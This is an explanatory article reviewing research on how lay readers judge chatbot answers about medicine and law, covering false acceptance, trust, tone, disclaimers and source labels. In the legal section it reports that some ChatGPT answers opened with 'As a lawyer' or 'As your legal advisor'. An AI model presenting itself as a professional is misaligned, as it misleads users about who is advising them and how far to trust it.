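# How non-experts can evaluate language model answers in specialised fields such as medicine and law

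## What it means for a non-expert to evaluate an answer

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions about specialised fields such as medicine and law, and most people who read those answers have no training in the field. Evaluating an answer means judging whether it is good enough for some purpose, such as acting on it. A non-expert, or lay evaluator, is someone who makes that judgement without professional training in the field. Whether someone is a lay evaluator depends on the question, so a surgeon is one when reading an answer about a lease.

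Non-experts evaluate answers in three situations. Most often, someone asks a chatbot about a rash or an eviction notice and has to decide whether to act on the reply. Other people rate answers, either as paid raters or as users who click a thumbs-up, and developers train their models partly on these ratings. Some people also test a system on the public's behalf, as when a journalist or a consumer organisation puts fifty questions to a chatbot and publishes a verdict. A user who trusts a wrong answer mostly harms themselves or their family, while a tester who does so passes the mistake on to every reader. A rater who rewards wrong answers because they read well helps to train a model that produces more of them.

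In medicine, developers can hire professionals to rate answers, but a person reading an answer at home has no such panel to consult. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries who have reviewed over 700,000 sample answers, and whose comments become criteria for grading later ones.

### How many people ask

In June 2026, 51% of American adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they use AI chatbots. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), which draws on the same survey of 3,488 people, reports that 34% of adults use one for at least one of eight health reasons, or two-thirds of chatbot users. A quarter of all adults use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, and about 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor, a decision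 in which a wrong answer can cause serious harm.

In June 2026, OpenAI counted more than 230 million people worldwide asking ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. Five weeks later, *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the number at more than 300 million. These are the company's own counts, and a rise that steep may partly reflect a change in what it counts as a health question. US users also sent more than 40 million messages a week about another person's healthcare in October 2026, according to an OpenAI estimate reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026).

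There is less data on law. The best comes from JUSTICE, a British law reform charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, whose researchers surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had asked a chatbot for help with it. Among 18-to-24-year-olds with a dispute, the share was 26%. In a 2026 American survey by Clio, a company that sells software to lawyers, nearly one adult in four had used AI to answer a legal question. A practising lawyer cites that survey in Davies (2026), *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*. The two figures do not conflict, because Clio asked about any legal question and JUSTICE only about real disputes.

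Only 6% of the chatbot users in the British survey had no other source of help. On average, chatbot users drew on 3.7 sources, against 1.9 for everyone else, though they were less likely to have asked a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%). Around 32% of adults in England and Wales who have a legal problem get no professional support at all, according to the Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*. The board, which oversees the regulation of lawyers there, also found that almost no standards exist specifically for legal AI tools sold to consumers. Many people without professional support therefore have to do much of the quality control themselves when they read a chatbot's answer.

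### What a lay reader can and cannot judge

Anyone who can read an answer can judge whether it is clear, whether its tone suits the situation, and whether it addresses the question. A lay reader is arguably a better judge of clarity than an expert, who may not notice which words a non-expert would find difficult. To judge correctness, completeness and safety, a reader also needs to know the relevant facts or find them out. Recognising an error requires knowing what is right, and noticing an omission requires knowing what the answer should have included, since the text doesn't show what is missing. Whether "rest at home and see how you feel" is safe advice depends on which illnesses could cause the symptoms.

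OpenAI says its physician-written rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer, assess six qualities: accuracy, safety, communication, context awareness, completeness and appropriate escalation (sending the person to professional care when needed). A lay reader can judge communication well and context awareness in part. Patients can tell whether the reply took account of what they typed, but usually not whether it should have asked for something they left out. Judging the other four qualities requires medical knowledge.

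Lay readers can judge whether an answer is coherent and concise, but those qualities reveal little about whether it is accurate. In an early study, *Credible Without Credit*, Peskoff and Stewart (2023) asked ten experts, in fields from radiology to ballroom dance, to write ten questions each. The experts then graded answers from two systems of the day, ChatGPT and YouChat, on scales from 1 to 5. Coherence averaged 4.5 and varied little between answers, while conciseness averaged 4.2. Accuracy varied widely, with 111 of the 200 answers receiving one of the top two grades and 38 receiving one of the bottom two. Because nearly all the answers were coherent, readers could not use coherence to pick out the inaccurate ones.

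In one of the failures, a toxicologist asked ChatGPT for the causes of non-anion gap acidosis, one kind of acid build-up in the blood, and it listed the causes of the other kind. The expert gave the answer the lowest grade. A lay reader would have seen a list of causes of acidosis and might reasonably have concluded that the answer at least addressed the question.

The evidence on whether better-written answers are more accurate is mixed. In Peskoff and Stewart's small sample, the more coherent and concise answers also tended to be somewhat more accurate. But a larger audit they cite, by Liu and colleagues in the same year, found that search chatbots' more fluent replies had worse citations. Both studies tested systems that are now obsolete, and answers have improved greatly since. In 2026 OpenAI had physicians write answers to health questions with unlimited time and internet access but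 no AI, and a separate panel of physicians rated the replies of its GPT-5.5 Instant model higher than the physicians' answers. This improvement makes bad answers rarer but not easier to recognise.

An answer can address a non-expert's question and still be inadequate, because the question itself may be the wrong one. For *Zoom in, Zoom out, Reframe*, Freeman, Ruparel and Vardoulakis (2025) interviewed 26 people who answer the public's questions for a living, including 11 healthcare professionals and four attorneys. A criminal defence attorney described a client in prison who asked whether he would win a new trial. The attorney thought it was more important to ask whether the client was willing to take the risk, since a retrial can end in a longer sentence. A chatbot that estimated the odds of winning would have fully answered the client's question without mentioning that risk. Davies gives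 a similar example from contract law, in which a business owner asks whether a late shipment lets her cancel an order. A chatbot may find the right paragraph of the contract, but a lawyer would also ask how she replied to the supplier when she heard the goods would be late, which she may not have thought to mention.

### The expert standard

To show that a lay reader misjudged an answer, a researcher needs to score the reader's judgement against an expert standard, meaning the judgement of qualified people.

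Building a standard for judging answers takes some work. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues showed that good answers from a model do not ensure good decisions by its users. Their experiment needed a standard for ten medical scenarios. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and the researchers combined their lists. A participant's choice of action counted as correct if it matched the first group's answer, and a condition counted as correct if it appeared on the combined list.

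The three doctors revised the ten scenarios until they agreed unanimously on all of them. That is sensible if the aim is a test with clear answers, but it made the test unlikely to include cases on which doctors would stay divided, which are common among real patients.

Peskoff and Stewart did not remove the disagreement, and their results are messier. Their experts seemed to judge accuracy by quite different standards. The opera specialist asked whether Maria Callas, born in New York to Greek parents, was American. One system answered no and the other yes, and the specialist gave both poor marks. A linguist marked an answer down as invalid while noting that some linguists would agree with it. A neuroscientist rated an answer completely accurate although it cited a journal article that neither she nor the researchers could find. Only one expert graded the answers to each question, so we can't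 tell from the study how often a second would have given a different grade.

Disagreement among experts does not make their standard arbitrary, since the two kinds of acidosis have different causes whoever is grading. It does limit what a score against one expert can mean, so a good study reports how often its experts agreed with each other. If two doctors agree on 85 answers out of 100, a lay reader who agrees with one of them on 80 is doing nearly as well as a second doctor would, though 80 looks mediocre against a perfect score. Some questions have no single right answer, because the answer depends on the person's circumstances or on what they are willing to risk. For these, a list of points the answer should cover works better as an expert standard than a verdict of right or wrong.

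### False acceptance and discrimination

In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 80 are right by the expert standard and 20 are wrong. A lay reader accepts 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones.

| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The reader accepts 86 answers, and 14 of those are wrong. Checking has therefore lowered the error rate only from 20% among all the answers to 16% among the accepted ones, and the reader has also rejected eight correct answers.

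False acceptance means judging a wrong answer to be right. This reader accepts 14 of the 20 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 70%. Discrimination is how well a reader separates right answers from wrong ones, as distinct from how readily they accept or reject answers in general. A simple measure is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones, here 90% minus 70%, or 20 percentage points.

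Two readers can have the same false acceptance rate but differ in how well they discriminate between right and wrong answers. Someone who ignored the text and accepted 70% of all answers at random would have the same false acceptance rate as this reader but would not discriminate at all, and 20% of the answers they accepted would still be wrong. A more suspicious reader might accept 70% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. That lowers false acceptance, but the gap between the two acceptance rates is still 20 points, the error rate among accepted answers only falls to 15%, and the reader rejects 24 good answers. Telling people to be more sceptical can have this effect. A reader who still accepted 90% of the right answers but only 20% of the wrong ones would do far better, with an error rate of about 5% among accepted answers.

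Accuracy doesn't show any of this. The original reader classifies 78 of the 100 answers correctly, but accepting every answer without reading it would score 80. Macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1, reduces this problem by averaging the F1 score for the right answers and the F1 score for the wrong ones, so that the 20 wrong answers count as much as the 80 right ones. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the answers the reader put in a category that belong there, and recall is the share of the answers belonging in that category that the reader put there. The original reader's macro-F1 is 0.61, compared with 0.44 for someone who accepts everything.

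The share of accepted answers that are wrong depends as much on how many answers were right to begin with as on the reader's skill. If the same reader evaluates 1,000 answers from a better model, 950 of them right, about 4% of the answers they accept will be wrong. With a test set that is half wrong, the figure for that reader is 44%. An error rate from an experiment therefore means little without knowing what share of the tested answers were right.

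### The steps of an evaluation

Judging answers is only one part of an evaluation. Suppose a volunteer at a tenants' group wants to know whether a chatbot gives sound advice about deposits, a subject that came up in the conversations JUSTICE collected. The evaluation has five steps, and it can go wrong at any of them.

1. Choose a scenario, meaning a described situation with a question, to put to the model. The volunteer has to decide which facts to include, and may not know that the answer depends on which part of the UK the flat is in.
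2. Get the answer. The volunteer should record the exact wording, the date and the version of the model, because a result from one version may not hold for the next.
3. Judge it. This is the reading that the 100-answer example describes, with false acceptance as the main danger.
4. Check it against something other than the volunteer's own impression: a source, another AI system, or ten minutes of a housing lawyer's time.
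5. Generalise from it. Twenty sound answers about deposits are evidence about the next deposit question, and much weaker evidence about evictions. Private users take this step too, usually without noticing, when a few good answers on subjects they know persuade them to trust the chatbot on one they don't.

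## How lay readers judge medical answers

Two experiments on how often lay readers accept bad medical answers produced very different results. Participants called 87% of the bad answers valid in one experiment, but judged bad answers accurate only 23% of the time in the other. Both groups were adults recruited online, so most of the difference probably comes from the answers and how the researchers presented them.

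### An experiment in which readers missed most of the problems

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Their paper, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), appeared in NEJM AI a year later as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025). The version of GPT-3 they used, text-davinci-2, is older than ChatGPT and much weaker than the models people use now. Four physicians graded the accuracy of each GPT-3 answer as "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as high accuracy if no physician said "no" and at most two said "maybe". By that rule, 56% of the answers had high accuracy and 44% had low.

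The researchers then picked 30 answers by doctors and 30 high-accuracy and 30 low-accuracy answers by GPT-3, and ran three experiments with about 100 people each. Every participant read ten questions, each with one answer.

In the first experiment, participants judged whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right for 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the high-accuracy GPT-3 answers and 50% of the low-accuracy ones, about the same as chance. Their confidence averaged around 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, and was about the same when they were wrong. People who can't tell who wrote an answer may still notice that it is bad.

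The second experiment tested that more directly by asking participants whether each answer was valid, without telling them its source. They accepted 95% of the high-accuracy GPT-3 answers, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. False acceptance was 87%, and discrimination between GPT-3's better and worse answers was only 8 percentage points. Trust ratings fell in the same order, at 4.26, 4.06 and 3.85 out of 5. Participants were about as willing to follow the low-accuracy advice (3.85) as the doctors' (3.68), and the difference was not statistically significant.

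One HealthTap user asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help but that "this is not guaranteed". To someone who has never heard of the condition, that sounds like a careful doctor's answer.

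The 87% probably overstates how easily people accept a false answer, because of how the researchers built their expert standard. One "yes" and three "maybes" were enough to put an answer in the low-accuracy group, so the group can include answers that physicians doubted but didn't judge wrong. The four graders also knew that a machine had written every answer they graded. When six other physicians graded GPT-3's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Physicians who did know the source marked GPT-3's answers significantly lower. Some decent answers may therefore have ended up in the low-accuracy group, which would make readers seem worse at spotting false answers than they were.

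The doctors' answers are also a weak comparison. As PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* pointed out, doctors on such forums usually write voluntarily, and probably aim to be useful rather than thorough. Some of their replies are hard to read. One, on how a football player should tape his fingers, has several misspellings and an unclosed bracket. Participants rated their understanding of the doctors' answers at 3.97 out of 5, against about 4.5 for GPT-3's, which may be because the doctors' answers were badly written.

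### Studies in which readers were harder to convince

The lower figure comes from *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), which reports a survey run in August 2025. The 115 participants, most of them in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, rated 15 short chatbot replies about chest pain, a rash, headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child with a high fever. Genspark, an AI service, had written ten accurate and five inaccurate replies on request. Participants' trust was about two points lower for the inaccurate replies on a seven-point scale. On average, 75% of participants agreed that an accurate reply was accurate, and 23% agreed that an inaccurate reply was accurate. The gap was about 53 percentage points, compared with 8 in the GPT-3 experiment. A fifth of the responses to inaccurate replies were neutral, whereas Shekar and colleagues' yes-or-no question had no neutral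 option.

The readers caught some errors much more often than others. Only 11% accepted a reply which said that heartburn is never dangerous and should be ignored, while 36% accepted one that attributed a headache with disturbed vision to probable eye strain or dehydration. Denecke and Gabarron judged the accuracy of the replies themselves, and no clinician checked their labels. This hardly matters for the heartburn reply, but it makes the exact rates for subtler ones debatable. Age, self-rated health literacy and experience with medical chatbots did not predict how much people trusted the replies.

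Patients can also be much warier of chatbots than either experiment suggests. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, collected 4,257 written consultations between cancer patients and 17 Chinese oncologists, and had GPT-4 answer the same patients' messages in May and June 2024. A panel of 20 people in treatment for cancer rated how trustworthy both sets of replies were. When a patient had wanted a symptom or test result explained, the panel found nearly 78% of the replies from either source at least moderately trustworthy. When the patient had wanted a decision about treatment, the panel gave that rating to 93% of the physicians' replies and 51% of GPT-4's.

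Most of the GPT-4 replies on treatment decisions that the patients distrusted were accurate. The oncologists graded 97% of GPT-4's replies on these questions as fully accurate, against 98% of the physicians'. The patients distrusted 933 of the 1,893 GPT-4 replies, while the oncologists found errors in 59. Even if the patients had distrusted all 59, about 94% of the replies they distrusted would have been accurate. GPT-4 did slightly worse at explaining symptoms and results, with 92% of replies fully accurate, but the patients trusted it more there. These results give no sign that the patients were telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones.

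The patients may have noticed a real problem that the accuracy grades missed. People who write to their own oncologist tend to leave out their medical history because the oncologist already knows it. GPT-4 didn't have that history and had no chance to get it. The oncologists rated 98% of its replies about treatment decisions fully complete. The patients rated only 65% of them at least moderately complete, compared with 88% of the physicians' replies. Someone who asks which treatment to have may feel that a correct account of the options doesn't answer the question.

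In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT 3.5 with physicians at Hannover Medical School on 70 questions about medicines, nearly all from other doctors, that arrived between June and October 2023. The evaluator they call the "beginner" found factual errors in 32 of ChatGPT's replies and in only 4 of the physicians'. Because this evaluator was a doctor with a year of professional experience, training in internal medicine and clinical toxicology, the result does not show whether lay readers can spot a chatbot's errors.

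The study shows that spotting errors is hard even with training, but it doesn't show how well lay people can do it. ChatGPT described Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller, and tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative. A first-year doctor will probably notice both errors, while most lay readers would have to look the names up. Yet the evaluator with four years' experience flagged errors in only 23 of ChatGPT's replies, fewer than the least experienced evaluator, and a specialist with 23 years' experience flagged 39. The three agreed almost perfectly on which of two replies was better (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but much less on whether a reply contained an error (0.49).

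### Why the results differ

The size of an error probably matters most to whether readers catch it. Denecke and Gabarron's results support this, since false acceptance ranged from 11% to 36% among the same readers in the same survey. Their inaccurate replies came from an AI service they had asked for inaccurate advice, and such a request, about heartburn for example, may well produce something crude. GPT-3 made its errors without being asked to, and the physicians often responded to them with a "maybe". Current models make fewer gross mistakes, so their remaining errors are likely to be plausible. If so, readers today may miss a larger share of them than the 23% suggests.

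How well lay readers can judge an answer also depends on the kind of question. Most adults have heard that chest pain can be an emergency and that a child's high fever needs watching, so they have something to compare a reply with. Few have such knowledge about nerve pain years after a brain injury, or about taking cannabis with blood pressure tablets, both of which came up on HealthTap.

People trust chatbots less with diagnosis and treatment than with logistical tasks, even before they read an answer. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, asked 392 American adults how far they could trust a chatbot with various tasks. Average trust was 3.94 out of 5 for logistical matters such as appointments, 3.52 for advice on prevention, and 2.9 for both diagnosis and treatment. Such caution is sensible when an error could do serious harm, but it applies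 to good and bad advice alike.

The way answers were presented may explain some of the remaining difference between the studies. Shekar and colleagues' participants saw only one answer to each question, so they had nothing to compare it with. In the cancer and drug-information studies, each evaluator saw both a physician's and a chatbot's reply to the same question. Denecke and Gabarron's participants read three replies about each complaint, on separate pages, but could go back and change their ratings. One of the three replies about chest pain said that it could be a heart attack and that the user should call an ambulance, which makes a less urgent reply look suspicious.

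A second reply is especially useful for finding omissions. Bai and colleagues describe a patient with a history of breast cancer and persistent back pain, which GPT-4 attributed to muscles or bones. A physician would have considered whether the cancer had spread. Someone who reads only GPT-4's explanation has no reason to think of this, but would at least know to ask about it after reading a second reply that mentioned it. None of these researchers showed the same answers singly to some people and in pairs to others, so the size of this effect is unknown.

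The people judging also had different things at stake. Shekar and colleagues asked participants to imagine being the patient, whereas Bai and colleagues' panel was made up of people in treatment for cancer who had exchanged messages with oncologists. In all of these studies, people only rated the replies. The Oxford trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, which had 1,298 participants, instead tested what people do after a conversation with a chatbot.

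### Confident and tentative wording

Denecke and Gabarron's survey gives little support to the common worry that chatbots persuade by sounding sure of themselves. Participants rated how confident 15 replies sounded, eight of them worded confidently and seven tentatively. The tentative replies averaged 5.0 out of 7 and the confident ones 4.9. Ratings differed much more by accuracy, averaging 5.4 for accurate replies and 4.0 for inaccurate ones. A confidently worded reply about heartburn, which began "That's nothing to worry about—just ignore it", scored only 4.0, while a tentative but accurate reply about a rash scored 5.7. Participants seem to have judged how confident a reply sounded partly by whether they believed it.

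Tentative wording may even make readers more likely to accept an error. On average, 31% of participants accepted the two tentative inaccurate replies, and 17% accepted the three confident ones. Five replies about five different complaints are far too few to establish this, and the survey didn't vary tone and accuracy independently. But the pattern fits GPT-3's answer about lung surgery. A flat statement that heartburn is never dangerous is easy to doubt because a single counterexample refutes it, while "probably just eye strain" is harder to contradict and resembles the way careful doctors talk.

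### Conversational style

There is better evidence that a chatty manner wins trust. *Chat but Verify*, by Liao and Sundar in the Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication, describes an experiment with 477 adults who thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. The researchers had planted false claims in its replies, including one that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

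All participants went through the same scripted dialogue, according to Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of the study. For some, the assistant greeted the user, made small talk, referred back to earlier details and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if typing. The others got a version without these features.

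Participants trusted the assistant more when it made small talk. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the "negative machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and incapable of human judgement. Small talk weakened that belief but, according to the newspaper, did not make people think the assistant was more accurate or objective. The friendly manner apparently increased trust only by removing a reason for doubt.

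Because every participant received false information, the experiment can't show whether a chatty style makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones or more willing to accept whatever they read. The second seems more likely, since small talk has no bearing on whether a claim about ginger is true. Yazan (2026) found a related effect in an experiment whose participants could also search the web. A warm style indirectly increased reliance on the chatbot by making users more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

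Liao and Sundar also gave some participants a way to check the claims. One group only saw a cue that the information might need checking, another had to click a button to verify it before going on, and a third could choose whether to click. The cue alone had almost no effect. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and 61 of the 122 who had the choice did so. Yazan's results suggest that those who didn't click may have been the people who already trusted chatbots, because in that study the decision to check depended mainly on users' existing trust and hardly at all on the answer itself, which would make the people who trust chatbots most the least likely to find out when one has misled them.

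### Disclaimers

Disclaimers such as "this advice is not a substitute for professional medical opinion" are supposed to send readers to a doctor. Denecke and Gabarron put disclaimers on seven of their replies and asked participants whether they would seek a second opinion. The share who said yes ranged from 50% to 89% across those seven replies, and was 88% for two replies without a disclaimer.

The three replies for which the largest shares of people wanted a second opinion were all inaccurate, and only one of them carried a disclaimer. People apparently wanted a second opinion when they disbelieved the first, with or without a disclaimer. That is reassuring about errors they notice, but disclaimers are most needed on errors that readers find convincing. The survey provides very little evidence about those, because only one of its five inaccurate replies carried a disclaimer. The wording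 of the disclaimers also varied between replies. Liao and Sundar's experiment is a cleaner test of a general warning, because participants were randomly assigned to see its cue or not. The cue did almost nothing to reduce trust in false advice.

Bai and colleagues deleted GPT-4's disclaimers and its recommendations to see a professional before showing anyone its replies, so as not to reveal the source. Nov and colleagues removed ChatGPT's advice to consult a doctor. Neither study therefore shows how people would respond to such lines, which they may see when using a chatbot at home.

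### Length

In the GPT-3 experiment, readers preferred GPT-3's high-accuracy answers to the doctors', although they were slightly shorter, averaging 44 words compared with 47. GPT-3's low-accuracy answers averaged 40. Length therefore can't explain the preference in that experiment, though longer answers look more thorough and many suspect that people prefer chatbots because they write more. In the Hannover study, all three evaluators nearly always preferred the physicians' replies, even though ChatGPT's were more than twice as long, with a median of 186 words compared with 77.

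Other studies don't separate the effect of length from that of the other distinctive features of chatbots' writing. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reviewed ten studies published up to March 2025. Chatbots' replies tended to be longer and contain more information. In the four studies whose results the reviewers could combine, evaluators also rated chatbots' replies about one standard deviation more empathetic. Only two of the ten studies looked at trust.

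Long answers can also lower a chatbot's ratings. In the study by Bai and colleagues, oncologists thought GPT-4 showed more empathy than the physicians did, while patients thought the opposite. The researchers suspect that patients struggled to find the important point in GPT-4's long replies. None of these studies varied the length of an answer while keeping its content the same, so the effect of length alone is still unknown.

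### The label "doctor" or "AI"

Readers' beliefs about who wrote an answer also affect their ratings. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, separated the effect of the stated author from that of the text. They took 65 questions from a Reddit forum where physicians answer the public, each with one reply from a physician and one from ChatGPT, and showed 1,454 Americans one question and one reply each. The researchers told some participants the true author and others the wrong one. The average trust ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were as follows.

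| | Label: chatbot | Label: physician |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT wrote the reply | 3.58 | 3.94 |
| A physician wrote the reply | 2.76 | 3.12 |

The physician label raised trust by 0.36 points and ChatGPT's text raised it by 0.82 points, and neither effect depended on the other. The text therefore had more than twice the effect of the label, and people gave the highest trust ratings to ChatGPT's text when it was labelled as a physician's. Ratings of quality and empathy followed the same pattern.

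Ruben and colleagues also had assistants describe the style of each reply without knowing who had written it. Physicians' replies seemed far more hurried, scoring 2.42 on a three-point scale against 1.11 for ChatGPT's. The physicians were writing on a public forum in whatever time they had. ChatGPT's replies were more structured, offered more reassurance and responded more to what the patient had written, but used the same amount of jargon. A lay reader can judge all of these qualities. The researchers did not assess whether the replies were correct, so it is unclear whether the higher trust in ChatGPT's text was deserved.

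In their third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told each participant at the start that all the answers came from a doctor, from an AI, or from a doctor helped by an AI. The label had a smaller and less consistent effect here. The doctor label raised trust in GPT-3's high-accuracy answers but had no detectable effect on trust in its low-accuracy ones. Readers may have sensed that something was wrong with the less accurate answers, which would be a slight sign that they could tell the two apart. But the difference could easily be due to chance, because only 100 people were spread over three labels and three kinds of answer.

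Labels sway both lay readers and the physicians who set the expert standard, so anyone comparing a chatbot with a human source should hide who wrote each answer. Even then, readers may recognise the chatbot's writing. Nov and colleagues had ChatGPT match the length of a clinician's replies, and participants, who were promised a bonus for correct guesses, still identified the author about 65% of the time. In the Hannover study, where ChatGPT's replies had no length limit, the three evaluators recognised them in 209 of 210 cases.

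## How lay readers judge legal answers

Participants in the medical experiments judged whether an answer was valid, accurate or trustworthy. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) instead asked people whether they would feel confident acting on legal advice. Their three experiments involved 288 adults living in the UK, and nobody checked whether the advice was correct. When participants didn't know the source, they were slightly more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on lawyers' advice.

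### ChatGPT's advice compared with lawyers'

The researchers consulted legal professionals to prepare 18 short questions modelled on posts to a Reddit forum about British legal problems, with six each on traffic, planning and property law. ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, answered all 18, and each of three British lawyers answered the six in their own field. The lawyers were unpaid and often took days or weeks to reply. One also co-wrote the paper, but the paper reports that none of the three had seen ChatGPT's answers or knew how the study would use theirs. ChatGPT and the lawyers all had to keep their advice short. When a lawyer began by restating the facts, the researchers cut that part and had legal experts confirm that the meaning hadn't changed.

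In the first experiment, 100 people each read all 18 questions, nine with ChatGPT's answer and nine with a lawyer's. They rated their agreement with the statement "I would feel confident acting on the advice provided" from 1 to 9. Half saw each answer labelled with its author. The second experiment repeated the unlabelled version with 78 new people.

| Average willingness to act | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
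| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Experiment 1, source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Experiment 2, source hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When the source was hidden, people preferred ChatGPT's advice by half a point in the first experiment and a quarter of a point in the second. The difference was not statistically significant when the source was shown. The labels seem to have helped the lawyers' advice more than ChatGPT's, but the evidence is weak (a Bayes factor of 1.58, where 1 means no evidence either way). It is more striking that people were, on average, fairly confident about acting on the advice after reading a single paragraph, whoever had written it.

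Three of ChatGPT's 18 answers opened with words such as "As a lawyer" or "As your legal advisor". The researchers removed these words only for the third experiment, so some participants in the first two may have thought a lawyer wrote those answers. This probably explains only part of the preference for ChatGPT's answers, since the words would have had to raise each of the three answers' scores by about three points to produce the whole gap in the first experiment.

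The third experiment tested whether people could tell the two sources apart. Another 110 participants rated each answer from 1 ("Definitely LLM generated") to 6 ("Definitely lawyer generated"). Given one answer from each source, the average participant would have rated the lawyer's higher 59% of the time, which is reliably but only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Being able to identify who wrote an answer may also be unrelated to being able to tell sound advice from unsound.

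### Willingness to act is not accuracy

Nobody can calculate a false acceptance rate from these ratings without an expert standard, because the participants judged well only if ChatGPT's advice was better than the lawyers'. Schneiders and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that legal experts assess the answers. The paper prints three of the pairs in full, and they show what a reader of only one answer could have missed.

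In one case, someone's father had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The lawyer presumed this meant section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which is about breaking the traffic rules set for a particular road. ChatGPT accepted the name the user had given and said that the section prohibits causing an unnecessary obstruction. The two answers describe different offences, and either would probably satisfy someone who read it alone.

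In another example, a council had refused a homeowner permission for a metal fence and told them to build a basic timber one. ChatGPT advised complying with the council. The lawyer wrote that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless the house is a listed building or stands in a conservation area or national park. The homeowner would know whether any of those exceptions applied, but ChatGPT's answer gave them no reason to think that this could determine whether they needed permission.

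### Do readers take complexity for quality?

Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have preferred ChatGPT's advice because it was harder to read. They measured readability with Lix, which adds the average number of words per sentence to the percentage of words longer than six letters. ChatGPT's answers averaged 72 (very difficult) and the lawyers' averaged 57 (difficult).

The data can't show whether complexity explains the preference, because complexity and authorship were almost perfectly correlated. Lix scores ranged from 60 to 79 for ChatGPT and from 49 to 65 for the lawyers. Any other difference between the two sets of answers could explain the preference equally well. ChatGPT's answers were shorter, for instance, averaging 124 words compared with the lawyers' 170. Lix is also a crude measure of how hard legal advice is to follow, since it counts "waiver" as an easy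 word and "landlords" as a hard one.

The medical studies give some reason to doubt that people prefer a chatbot's legal answers because they are more complex. Participants in the GPT-3 experiment preferred the chatbot's answers and found them easier to understand than the doctors'. Ruben and colleagues found that people trusted ChatGPT's replies more than physicians', although both used the same amount of jargon. People can therefore prefer a chatbot's answers even when they aren't more complex, though readers may judge legal answers differently because many expect legal writing to be dense.

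The wording of the rating question may matter more. The three ChatGPT answers printed in full all end by telling the reader what to do next, such as gathering evidence or contacting a housing charity, but only one of the three lawyers' answers does. The property lawyer, asked about a landlord who had allowed a dog and then threatened eviction, mostly weighed the arguments and called one of them hard to make. People asked how confident they would feel acting on advice may well rate it higher if it names an action, particularly one as safe as consulting a solicitor. Three pairs are too few to show that this happened. A proper test would give people the same advice in simple and complex wording, with and without a next step.

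### What makes legal answers hard to judge

An answer about eviction may be correct in Ohio but wrong in Scotland, unlike an answer about a rash. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-5.5's answer to someone who had shouted "I resign" at a manager and walked out. The answer began by stating the assumption that the user was in California. A reader elsewhere can spot that assumption and correct it. If the answer had applied Californian law without mentioning the state, only someone who already knew that employment law varies by place would have thought to ask which law it used.

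Deadlines cause a similar problem. An answer can describe someone's rights correctly but leave out the date by which they have to act, and a reader who doesn't know there is a deadline won't notice the omission. In some areas of law the mistake can't be repaired, and Escher and colleagues give the example of missed deadlines in American deportation proceedings.

Legal answers also depend on facts that users have no reason to mention. In the dog case, the lawyer pointed out that the tenant's position would be much weaker if the lease said that its terms could only be changed in writing. ChatGPT told the tenant to look for evidence of the landlord's spoken consent and didn't mention such a clause. The tenant could have checked the lease for one in a few minutes, but would have needed to know to look for it.

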